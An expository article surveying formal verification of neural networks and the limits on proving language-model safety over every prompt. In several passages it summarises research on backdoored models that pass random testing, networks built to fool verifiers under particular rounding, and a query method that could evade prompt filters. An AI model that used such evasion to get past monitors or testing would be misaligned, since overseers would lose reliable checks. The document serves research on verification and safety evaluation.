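# Can exhaustive guarantees over every input extend from toy networks to language models?

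## What an exhaustive guarantee is, with small networks that have one

An exhaustive guarantee about a neural network is a proof that the network behaves as required on every input it could receive. Such proofs belong to formal verification, a field that began with ordinary computer programs and now covers neural networks too. For a very small network, the proof can consist of running the network on every possible input and checking each answer. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, accept far too many inputs for this method. Whether another method could give a comparable guarantee for them is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what one wants guaranteed.

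A tokenizer, a small separate program, cuts text into tokens before a language model reads it. Tokens can be words, fragments of words, single characters or bytes. For Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The vocabulary is the set of all tokens a model can read, and its size is v. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) reports vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, from 2019, 128,000 for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3. The context length, n, is the most tokens a model can read at once. Anthropic's overview page for *Claude Fable 5.1*, a model released in September 2026, lists a context length of one million tokens.

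A forward pass is one run of the network on one input. In a language model, it takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a predicted probability for each token in the vocabulary to come next. Software then draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating until it draws a special end-of-response token. Most of the small networks below give their entire answer in a single forward pass.

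A guarantee also needs an input domain, the set of all inputs it has to cover, and a specification, the exact statement of the property. Some properties can be written as formulas. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the examples of a network that outputs the largest of its inputs, one that sorts them, and one whose loan decisions stay the same when only the applicant's gender changes. It is much harder to define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog, and Bollig notes that anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network. For text, researchers often use an oracle, a fixed program that decides whether a given output violates the specification. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) accepts any oracle from a string match to a learned classifier. Its guarantees hold relative to that oracle, which may differ from a person in which outputs it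 classifies as "toxic" or "insecure".

Bollig's lecture notes also contain about the smallest network one could wish for with a universal guarantee, meaning a proved statement that a property holds for every input in the domain. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂, 0) − max(−x₂, 0).

The last two terms always combine to x₂, so the output is max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two numbers. This one line of algebra covers infinitely many inputs. Bollig also gives a network of the same shape with untidy weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so it fails the specification "outputs the maximum". It might meet a looser specification, with a stated tolerance over a stated range, but somebody would have to prove that.

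### Claims that fall short of a universal guarantee

An average-case guarantee is a proved lower bound on the share of inputs that a network handles correctly. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved such bounds for small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. A proof that accuracy is at least 95% does not identify the inputs, up to 5% of the total, that the network gets wrong, and an attacker who can choose the inputs may search for them. A bound can also be vacuous, meaning true but too weak to be useful, such as "accuracy is at least 0%".

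Language models add a further complication because the software draws tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore compute lower and upper limits on the probability that the reply to a given prompt satisfies an oracle. These limits are guaranteed to hold, but only for that prompt, so changing even one word requires a new calculation.

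A clean test record is weaker still. Testers saw no failure on a sample of inputs, but without further assumptions they can conclude nothing about inputs outside the sample.

In verification research, a method is sound if every property it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true property of the kind it handles. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, observe that methods that search for failures and answer "verified" whenever they find none are complete but not sound. They are complete because a search cannot find failures that do not exist, and unsound because it may miss failures that do exist. The same is true of ordinary testing. Running every input in a finite domain is both sound and complete, provided the computer's arithmetic causes no trouble, which takes some work to ensure.

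### Enumerating learned programs

Today's language models are built on transformers, a type of network whose weights are usually hard to read as an algorithm. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, designed a constrained version. Training gradually forces each component into discrete choices, and a fixed procedure then converts the network into readable Python code. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 of these networks on nine small tasks and looked for errors not visible in their accuracy scores.

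The choice of score alone hid some of the errors. Earlier studies reported token accuracy, the share of individual output positions that are right. Lee and colleagues also measured sequence accuracy, the share of complete answers that are right. Their selected baseline for addition got 75.12% of tokens right but only 2.73% of complete answers.

Even a program with a perfect sequence score on its test sample can fail on other inputs. In the histogram task, the network has to label each value with the number of times it occurs, so the correct output for [1, 5, 1, 2] is [2, 1, 2, 1]. The inputs are the 6 + 6² + … + 6⁷ = 335,922 strings of one to seven values over six symbols. One trained program answered every string in its test sample correctly, but an automated solver found that it returns six instead of seven at every position when given seven copies of the value 4. The Python code shows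 that the program counts to seven correctly but picks its answer from a list of labels that came from the training data. No training example had seven as a label, so the list stops at six.

Lee and colleagues tested a second network on the whole domain, using the same design but a different random start. It got 42 of the 335,922 strings wrong, or about one in 8,000. It failed on all six strings that consist of seven identical values, and on 36 of the 216 strings in which the most common value occurs six times. The missing label cannot explain those 36 errors, because six was on the list of labels. A test of 2,000 strings drawn uniformly at random from the domain would miss all 42 about 78% of the time.

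To remedy this, Lee and colleagues retrained from scratch with more high-count examples, using five random starts. They ran each of the five resulting networks on all 335,922 strings, and none made an error. Running a network on every input and recording the results is called brute-force proof, and here it gives a universal guarantee for those five networks on that domain. The guarantee applies to the networks in their discrete form. Lee and colleagues evaluate the extracted Python separately because they do not assume that it always agrees with the discrete networks.

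Sorting went less well. The first sorting network also had a perfect sample score, but it turned six copies of 3 into [1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3]. Several changes to the training data made the results worse, and one raised the average number of failures from 11 to about 230. Only one of about 30 exploratory retraining runs produced a network that passed on all 19,530 inputs. Enumeration therefore certifies one particular set of weights, without any assurance about the next network trained with the same recipe.

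Lee and colleagues used Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints has a solution. They translated the network and its specification into constraints and had Z3 search for an input that breaks the specification. If Z3 reports that none exists, that result is only as reliable as the translation. They timed it on "double histogram", where the answer at each position is the number of distinct values that occur as often as the value there. At total length seven, which is a start token plus six values, there are 46,656 possible strings, and Z3 needed 5,923 seconds (about 100 minutes). At total length eight, it had not finished after eight hours. Plain enumeration then checked all 279,936 strings of that length and found no error. Enumeration did better on this small domain, but Lee and colleagues caution that timings from one program and one encoding don't establish a general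 rule. Enumeration also slows down as inputs get longer, because each added position multiplies the work by six.

### When running every input counts as a proof

Computers round numbers they can't store exactly. The common float32 format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it can store every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 exactly, but not 2²⁴ + 1. In an example from Szász and colleagues, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in float32 and 1 in the more precise double format. The order of the terms also matters. In double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

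A forward pass consists largely of long sums, and the order of addition can change the result because of rounding. That order differs between machines and sometimes between runs on the same machine, so a brute-force check on one computer does not strictly cover another. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave in a chosen deployment environment, and the method worked against every verifier they tested. Commercial services have a related problem. Anthropic warns its customers that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness.

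Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, give a condition under which the rounding problem disappears. Their networks have an unusual origin. A language model wrote the weights directly from a plain-language description of the task, with no training data, and most of the weights are small integers or short binary fractions. Consider one unit in one layer, which adds up weights times inputs plus a constant. Pick a power of two so small that every term is a whole multiple of it, and write the terms in those multiples as Ŵⱼx̂ⱼ and b̂. The condition is

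M = Σⱼ |Ŵⱼx̂ⱼ| + |b̂| ≤ 2²⁴

for every unit and every input in the domain. Any partial sum, in any order, is then a whole number no larger than 2²⁴ in size, and float32 holds it exactly. No rounding takes place, so the order cannot matter. The outputs of the layer are again exact multiples of a power of two, and the same argument applies to the next layer. Under this condition, running every input once in float32 is a proof for every machine that follows the standard rules of 32-bit arithmetic. It is not a proof for 16-bit formats, for the reduced-precision TF32 mode, or for some fast convolution algorithms that form other intermediate values.

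The networks in the suite satisfy the condition comfortably, with one exception among those certified exact. The Roman numeral reader has weights such as 0.01, which short binary fractions can't represent exactly. For this network, Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead bounded the total error at 0.0088, well below the 0.5 needed to produce a wrong answer.

### Certificates that skip most of the inputs

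Twelve of the fifteen networks in the suite received a certificate of exactness. Five of the certificates come from checking every input, and the other seven cover domains too large to enumerate.

| Task | Domain | Certificate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic unit | 327,680 inputs | enumeration | 4.5 s |
| Day of the week | all dates from 1600 to 2399 | enumeration | 8 s |
| Roman numerals | 1 to 3,999 | enumeration with an error bound | 0.2 s |
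| Tic-tac-toe | all games | enumeration | under 2 s |
| Network routing | 2³² addresses | enumeration of the 2²⁰ patterns that matter | 23 s |
| Luhn card checksum | 10¹⁶ digit strings | dynamic programming, 145 states | 0.1 s |
| Sudoku validity | 9⁸¹ filled grids | weights match a template, plus a counting argument | under 1 s |
| Hydrogen counts | molecules of a stated type | weights match a template, plus a counting argument | under 1 s |
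| Chess check | boards of a stated type | Z3, square by square | 63 s |
| Gene finder | DNA of any length | search over 3 reachable states | under 1 s |
| Shortest paths | graphs of any size, distances up to 4,096 | local check and induction | 2 s |
| Maze distance | grids of any size, up to 1.39 million steps | local check and induction | under 1 s |

The network for the Luhn checksum, which catches mistyped card numbers, can be certified without testing every input. Testing 10¹⁶ strings at a million a second would take about 317 years. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead process the digits one position at a time, keeping only the distinct combinations of the network's running sums and the true checksum's remainder at that point. Strings with the same combination are interchangeable from there on, and only 145 combinations ever arise. For the gene finder, the guarantee extends to strings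 of every length. It reads DNA three letters at a time, and the 64 possible triplets move it among only three internal states, so 192 checks are enough.

Proof length, the usual measure here, is the amount of computation needed to check a guarantee. A compact proof is one much shorter than brute force that still gives a useful bound, and the Luhn certificate is an extreme case. A universal guarantee is therefore possible even over a huge domain if the network is simple enough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their check needs little computation because of how their networks were produced, with few active units and a structure that keeps the number of reachable states tiny. Ordinary training does not ensure that a network has these properties.

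The certificates also revealed errors that tests missed. In an experiment on four of the networks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues altered single weights, and 567 of the altered networks were no longer exact. The certificates decided every case, but random tests, with 20,000 inputs each, missed 42 of the 567. Most of those 42 were in the routing network, where one route may govern only a small part of the address space. The shortest-path network had passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, yet it gives wrong answers at distances of 4,097 and above, as its proof predicted.

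An exhaustive guarantee does not protect against a mistaken specification. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a network computing an outdated tax schedule could be certified as easily as one computing the current schedule. Their tax network is one of the three not certified as exact, but the proof shows that its output is within $1.90 of the true tax on incomes up to $2 million. The other two are a decoder for noisy signals and a motion detector. No answer to their tasks is certain to be right, so they are compared with the best possible statistical rule.

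The successes all meet fairly restrictive conditions. The domain is tiny or reduces to a few states, the specification fits in a sentence or two, and an ordinary program can compute the right answer for comparison. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that for a stand-alone rule the program is simpler than the network, and they certified no transformers. Lee and colleagues did certify transformers, but those handle only six symbols and at most seven values. A language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, and for most of what people ask it, there is no formula for a correct reply.

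## The argument from the number of possible prompts

Counting the possible prompts makes a universal guarantee for a language model look hopeless. The argument has four premises:

1. The guarantee must cover every input that the model accepts.
2. A model with vocabulary size v and context length n accepts about vⁿ inputs.
3. Covering them costs about one check per input.
4. The thing to guarantee is the network itself.

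A guarantee therefore requires about vⁿ checks, far more than any computer could perform. This conclusion depends on all four premises, and researchers have found ways around each of them. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of rare bad behavior without trying to rule it out, so it doesn't have to cover every input. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) recommend verifying models on structured sets of prompts, such as all strings that fit a pattern, which can make the domain much easier to handle. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified their Luhn network with far fewer checks than there are inputs. A developer can also leave the network unverified and prove properties of the programs it writes or the actions it proposes.

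### How large the domain is

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁴ = 10²⁰ prompts of exactly four tokens. A computer that checked a trillion prompts per second would take 10⁸ seconds, or about three years, to check them all. There are 10²⁵ five-token prompts, which would take about 317,000 years. At 3.5 characters per token, five tokens is less than 20 characters of English. A computer 100,000 times as fast could check prompts only one token longer in the same time.

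GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context length of 1,024, so there are 50,257¹⁰²⁴ possible full-length prompts, or about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ (1,024 × log₁₀ 50,257 ≈ 4,814). Including shorter prompts raises the total by about 0.002%.

Checking every prompt is far less feasible for current models. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lists a context length of 1,048,576 tokens, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* gives the exact vocabulary size as 163,840. The same calculation yields about 10^5,467,716 prompts. Printed at 3,000 digits a page, that number would fill more than 1,800 pages. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the same context length for many open models from the fall of 2026, including a trillion-parameter model from Mistral with 204,800 tokens in its vocabulary.

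These figures cover only the number of prompts. Checking even one prompt can take a lot of computation, because the model picks tokens at random and so can give many different replies to the same prompt.

### Why a verifier that only asks questions must try everything

A black-box verifier can query a network and receive its outputs, but it has no access to its weights. Agarwal and colleagues state that, in the worst case, any sound black-box verifier needs a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs. The proof is a few lines long.

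Suppose the domain has N inputs, and a verifier certifies some correct network M after querying fewer than N of them. Let x* be an input it skipped, and let M* be a network that agrees with M everywhere except at x*, where its output violates the specification. The verifier makes the same queries on M* as on M and gets the same outputs, so it again reports "verified". That report is false, so the verifier is not sound. A sound verifier therefore has to query all N inputs before it can certify any network.

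Choosing each question based on earlier answers does not help, because M and M* give identical answers until the verifier asks about x*. Choosing at random helps very little. If the one bad input is equally likely to be anywhere, q queries find it with probability at most q/N. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a version for larger sets of bad inputs. If a share ε of the domain is bad and the bad inputs are randomly placed, m queries hit at least one with probability at most mε, whatever strategy the tester uses. A tester who had sent GPT-2 a trillion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have found a single bad prompt with probability below 10^-4784.

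The proof assumes that M* could exist. If the verifier knew the network belonged to a restricted family, far fewer queries might be enough, just as two points are enough to determine a straight line. Nobody has shown that language models belong to a family that rules out isolated failures, and there is some evidence against it. Srivastava points to research on backdoors, where language models behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in the prompt.

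The proof also doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the weights, which might distinguish M from M* without ever running x*. Bollig's one-line proof about the maximum of two numbers covers infinitely many inputs this way. So the third premise, that covering every input takes about one check per input, is correct for black-box testing but wrong as a general rule. Reading the weights may not help enough for a large transformer, though, and verification that uses them is also hard in the worst case.

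Agarwal and colleagues try to get past the bound by extracting a weighted automaton from a one-layer transformer. A weighted automaton is a machine with finitely many states and a numerical weight on each transition, and standard algorithms can verify some of its properties. As written, their extraction algorithm runs the network on every combination of a prefix and a suffix of up to θ tokens each. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and θ = 2, that means running all 10²⁰ four-token strings. Running only a sample would take much less compute, but the automaton might then not match the transformer on the rest.

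### Does it matter that most prompts are gibberish?

Almost all of the 10^4814 possible sequences of 1,024 tokens are nonsense, so one could reasonably object that a guarantee only needs to cover the prompts people actually write.

Most possible prompts are nonsense, but excluding them doesn't make enumeration feasible. Even if only two of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, sensible prompts of the full 1,024 tokens. Excluding nonsense helps only if the guarantee also changes from covering every prompt to covering nearly every prompt, weighted by how often it occurs. Sampling then becomes quite effective. Srivastava calculates that if one prompt in 1,000 triggers a failure, 2,996 independent samples will include such a prompt with 95% probability.

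Those samples have to resemble the prompts the model will later receive. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region, who drives in snow on nearly every trip. Similarly, toxic language may be rare in a test set but normal for some users. Almost any test would also miss a failure that occurs on one prompt in a billion, but a service that handles a billion prompts a day would produce that failure about once a day.

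An attacker can make the mismatch much worse by searching for prompts that cause a failure and sending only those. Srivastava constructs an extreme case using a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert without a secret key. Each prompt consists of two k-bit strings, x and π, and the model misbehaves exactly when f(π) = x. A random test prompt triggers the failure with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Someone with the key can compute a matching π for any x, so every prompt they send triggers the failure. The construction requires that testers cannot compute f, since otherwise they could choose π first and calculate x from it. It proves that such a model is possible but gives no evidence that any deployed model works like this.

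Nonsense prompts can also draw out useful information. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) approximated a model's predictions for a target prompt with a weighted combination of its predictions for unrelated prompts. They then generated coherent continuations of the target by querying the model only on nonsensical text. They note that this could bypass filters that inspect prompts for harmful content.

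The strength of the objection therefore depends on who writes the prompts. An average-case guarantee might be enough for a model that reads only text from trusted software. But some people will try to break a public chatbot, so the requirement to cover every prompt seems hard to drop entirely in that case.

### Does a model treat many prompts alike?

Many digit strings were interchangeable in the Luhn certificate, but a result from October 2025 seems to rule out the same for prompts to a language model. If many prompts were interchangeable, a proof might need far fewer than vⁿ checks.

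At each layer, a transformer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every position in the prompt. The last layer's vector at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely get different vectors there, which makes the map from prompts to vectors injective. The theorem covers every prompt up to the context length. It assumes that the initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, that training takes finitely many gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, and that all the network's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness.

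The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′, and considers the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

Because h is real-analytic, either it is zero for all weights or its zeros form a set of measure zero, like a curve on a sheet of paper, which a random point has probability zero of hitting. To rule out the first case, Nikolaou and colleagues give weights that separate the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, the embeddings of those tokens (the vectors that represent them at the input) can separate the prompts. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy information from the first mismatch to the last position. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the union of their zero sets still has measure zero. A gradient step can stretch or bend a region of weights but, outside another set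 of measure zero, can't flatten it, so training does not move the weights into that union.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in six models and found no two the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair in the final layer was 0.620 apart, while their threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors. For Gemma3-1B, this gave more than 343 billion further pairs, and none collided.

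The SipIt algorithm uses injectivity to recover a prompt from the vectors at all its positions. It tries tokens in the first position until the vector matches, then does the same for each later position. For a prompt of n tokens from a vocabulary of v, this takes at most n × v trials instead of vⁿ. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 20-token prompts exactly in 28 seconds on average. A search for bad prompts has no such shortcut in general, because there may be no way to tell after the first token whether it leads toward a failure.

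### Rounding and the injectivity theorem

The theorem is about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but computers store rounded numbers. The weights that a computer can store form a finite set, and any finite set has measure zero, so a statement that holds "except on a set of measure zero" strictly speaking guarantees nothing about a particular stored network. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the theorem to every layer but acknowledges that practical training on rounded numbers falls outside it.

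Counting shows that some prompts to Kimi K3 must collide, meaning that they produce the same final vector. The model card gives the vector's length as 7,168. If the software stores each entry in 16 bits, the vector can take at most 2¹¹⁴⁶⁸⁸ values, or fewer than 10^34,525. There are 10^5,467,716 possible prompts, so at least one vector must be shared by 10^5,433,191 or more of them. Collisions become unavoidable at a prompt length of about 6,600 tokens, well under 1% of the context length. The experiments found no collisions, which is consistent with this count because 100,000 prompts are a tiny sample.

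Such collisions may occur between a long sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the final vectors of two such sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. Past some length, the difference is too small for the computer's number format to represent. On large sets of ordinary text, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or with internal values rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number with 4-bit rounding. Nikolaou and colleagues found none even with 4-bit weights, probably because rounding the weights leaves the internal vectors at higher precision.

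These collisions are less useful for a proof than they might appear. Two prompts with the same final vector have the same probabilities for the next token, but the token after that depends on the vectors at earlier positions too. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, show that a transformer with limited precision can distinguish at most

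(1 + 2r/ε)ᵈᵐ

inputs of m positions, where d is the length of each vector, r bounds the size of its entries and ε is the precision. Since d runs into the thousands in large models, this limit is far above vᵐ. Rounding forces many prompts to share a final vector, but it need not make them equivalent for an entire reply.

### Why near-equivalence could still shorten a proof

A specification concerns outputs, so a proof can treat two prompts alike even if their internal vectors differ. Let h be the final vector for some prompt, and let fᵢ be the vector of output weights for token i. The score of token i is fᵢ · h, and the token with the highest score is the most likely to come next. Suppose token i beats token j by a gap g > 0. Then i still beats j for every vector h′ with

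‖h′ − h‖ < g / ‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖.

The smallest such radius over all j defines a ball, and a single calculation determines the most likely next token for every prompt whose vector lies inside it. This works even if the map from prompts to vectors is injective, because the prompts in the ball can all have different vectors.

The hard part is showing that a prompt's vector lies in the ball without running the prompt. Each check would also have to cover far more than 10²⁴ prompts, because at that size GPT-2 would still need 10^4790 checks. A useful proof has to exploit structure that repeats from one position to the next, as the Luhn certificate did, so that the computation no longer grows exponentially with prompt length.

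Golowich and colleagues found structure that might be of this kind. They studied a table of a model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, with a row for each prompt and a column for each possible pair of continuation and next token. If such a table has rank d, every row is a weighted sum of the same d basis rows, so d numbers summarize everything about a prompt that affects the model's predictions. The full table is too large to build, but in samples of up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, low-rank tables approximated the predictions of a wide range of models, and the quality of the approximation hardly changed as the samples grew.

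*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers, proves that an algorithm can learn an approximately low-rank model with a number of queries polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size and the text length. That is exponentially fewer than vⁿ, but the proof requires a more accurate approximation than they measured. The error must shrink like 1/dᶜ, where d is the rank and C is some large constant. In their experiment on OLMo2-1b, it shrank roughly like 1/d⁰·¹, so halving the error would require about a thousand times the rank. The theorem also guarantees only that the learned copy's overall distribution of text is close to the original's, so the two could differ completely on a prompt that the original would almost never produce but an attacker could type.

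## How hard verifying a transformer is in the worst case

A verifier can avoid trying every input by reading a network's weights, but complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, limits how much this can help. Most known results are discouraging, but they concern the hardest transformers anyone could construct, which may not resemble the ones companies train.

### From a safety property to a search

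In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that read a string of symbols and return a number. A transformer accepts a string if that number is 1. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a transformer accepts at least one string, given its full description, including its weights.

A safety property usually covers all inputs, while satisfiability concerns whether at least one accepted input exists, so a verifier has to work with the negation of the property. Sälzer and colleagues give the example of a transformer that should accept a message only if a value immediately follows every key. The negation is that it accepts some message in which a key has no value immediately after it, such as "key value key". The property holds if the transformer accepts no such message. The same method works for a chatbot if we treat the model and its oracle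 as a single program that accepts a prompt whenever the oracle finds a violation in the reply. The model meets its specification on every prompt exactly when this program accepts none.

Sälzer and colleagues consider only encoders, which read the whole string and give one answer. Encoder-decoder transformers, which also generate text, include encoders as a special case, so verifying them is at least as hard.

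### Undecidable, or decidable and slow

If strings can have any length, the satisfiability problem can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every transformer in the class. Sälzer and colleagues prove this for transformers with "hardmax" attention, where each position receives information only from the positions with the highest score. Real language models instead use softmax, a weighted average over positions. They also assume that the transformer receives each symbol's position i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i, and that it may use a small feed-forward network to help compute the attention scores.

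The proof by Sälzer and colleagues uses a tiling problem. Given some types of tile and rules about which may be neighbors, the problem is to decide whether the tiles can fill a triangle of some size, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, starting and ending with prescribed tiles. No algorithm can decide this for every set of tiles, because the rows can represent the successive steps of any computer program, and the last tile can represent the program halting. For each set of tiles, Sälzer and colleagues construct a four-layer transformer that reads a list of tiles and accepts it if the tiling is valid. Two layers work out the row and column of each tile, one compares neighbors, and the last collects the results. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a transformer accepts at least one input would also solve the tiling problem, so no such algorithm exists.

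The result still holds if the network computes with only about log n bits of precision on strings of length n. But it requires strings of unlimited length, which no actual language model accepts.

With a limit n on the length, the problem becomes decidable, since a computer can try every string within the limit. Its difficulty then depends on how n is written, because complexity theorists measure time relative to the size of the problem's description. If n is written in unary, as n tally marks, the problem is NP-complete, provided that the class of transformers includes the hardmax ones above. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for every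 problem in NP. NP would then equal P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

If the length limit n is written in binary, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that proofs can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Its complete problems are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm. The jump in difficulty comes partly from the notation, because one million takes only 20 binary digits to write, so a million-token prompt is exponentially longer than the written limit. The unary version is more informative for language models, since anyone hoping to verify a model presumably has enough compute to run it on one full-length prompt.

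Real computers use fixed-width arithmetic, which stores every value in a set number of bits. This makes the problem decidable even with no limit on input length. Such a network can distinguish only a limited number of situations. If its position information also repeats periodically, one can cut pieces out of a very long accepted string and the network will still accept it. So if the network accepts any string at all, it accepts one of at most exponential length, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME. For networks with arbitrary position information, Sälzer and colleagues prove that the problem is still decidable but NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME.

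Their hardness proofs all rely on hardmax, and they left open whether verifying softmax transformers is as hard. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) mentions a later proof by Sälzer and others that verification is also undecidable for softmax transformers if their precision is finite but has no upper limit.

### Small transformers that count very high

Bergsträßer and colleagues find an even higher complexity for transformers with a mask, which lets each position attend only to earlier ones, much as in language models. They consider strings such as

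0000a#0001b#0010a# … #1111b#

in which a four-bit counter runs from 0 to 15 and the letters obey some rule about neighbors. A small transformer can check that each block correctly follows the one before. It needs machinery for only four bits, but the shortest string it accepts has 96 symbols. With an N-bit counter, the size of the network grows polynomially in N and the length of that string grows exponentially.

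One can then stack many such strings as rows, with the counter as the column number. Attention can select the most recent block with the same counter value, which is the block directly above. Each row then acts as a computer memory with 2ᴺ cells, and the transformer can check that every row follows from the previous one under a given program's rules. If the program counts upward until the memory is full, the shortest accepted string has at least 2^(2ᴺ) rows.

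If a finite automaton accepts any string, it accepts one no longer than its number of states, so an automaton equivalent to this transformer would need at least about 2^(2ᴺ) states. Transformers can therefore be doubly exponentially more succinct than automata. This makes it infeasible in the worst case to verify a transformer by first converting it into an equivalent automaton, even though automata are easy to check.

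Two basic verification problems are EXPSPACE-complete: emptiness (whether a transformer accepts no strings) and equivalence (whether two transformers accept the same strings). EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Solving them may take doubly exponential time, because a memory of 2ᴺ bits has 2^(2ᴺ) possible states, or about 10³⁰⁸ for N = 10. A fast test for equivalence would be useful for checking that a compressed network behaves like the original.

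The NEXPTIME result for fixed-width arithmetic does not contradict this. Those networks have no mask and depend on repeating position information, so they can't pick out "the most recent block" in a very long string. The transformers of Bergsträßer and colleagues are also unusual in that each position copies from exactly one other position. The results also hold for fixed-precision arithmetic with a fixed order of operations, but Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the succinctness of fixed-precision softmax transformers for future work.

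### Why safety proofs may have to be long

The doubly exponential strings don't fit in any real model's context window. For N = 5, the bound is already 2³², or about 4.3 billion, while Kimi K3's context window holds about a million tokens. The bounded problem is therefore the relevant one for real models, and a failure there is easy to prove, because whoever finds a bad prompt can publish it and others can check it by running the model and applying the oracle. Even a full-length prompt for GPT-2 takes up only about 16,000 bits, or two kilobytes.

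*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies the specification that a model never reveals a protected secret, starting with models whose replies involve no randomness. For these models, deciding whether some prompt leaks the secret is NP-complete, and deciding whether the model is safe is coNP-complete. Every "no" answer to a coNP problem has a short proof, but a "yes" answer may not, so a safe model may have no short proof of its safety.

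Their argument starts from logical formulas such as

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b).

No choice of true and false for a and b satisfies this formula. The last part requires b to be false, and the first two parts then require a to be both true and false. To prove that a formula is satisfiable, one only has to write down values that work. Proving that it is unsatisfiable may require ruling out all 2ᵐ combinations of values for m variables, and nobody knows a type of proof that is short for every unsatisfiable formula. Feng and Stiller turn any such formula into a model that reads its prompt as a list of values and reveals the secret exactly when those values satisfy the formula, so the model is safe if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable.

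If every safe model had a short safety proof, with polynomial length and polynomial checking time, then every unsatisfiable formula would also have a short proof, through the model built from it. Every problem in coNP reduces to unsatisfiability, so NP and coNP would be equal. The same reasoning applies to the NP-complete case of Sälzer and colleagues, so unless NP = coNP, no proof system has short proofs for all safe transformers of that class, even if its proofs can refer to every weight.

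Verification is harder when the model samples its tokens at random. Suppose the specification allows each prompt to leak the secret with a probability of at most 1%. A single leak no longer proves a violation, because the specification permits occasional leaks. Checking a suspicious prompt exactly requires counting how many of the possible random draws lead to a leak. Feng and Stiller prove that certification in this setting is complete for coNP^PP, a class that is probably much harder than coNP. (PP contains problems about whether most of a huge number of random outcomes have some property.) If a prompt exceeds the limit by a clear margin, repeated sampling can confirm this with a small chance of error.

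### Where NP versus coNP stands

Nobody has settled whether NP equals coNP. If P equaled NP, NP would equal coNP, because an algorithm that finds the right answer works for both "yes" and "no". A proof that NP and coNP differ would therefore prove that P and NP differ. There seems to be no such proof, since Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 3, 2026) describes P versus NP as still open. There also seems to be no proof that NP and coNP are equal, since the web page *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (Go Check Yourself, December 5, 2026) lists the related questions about proof length as open.

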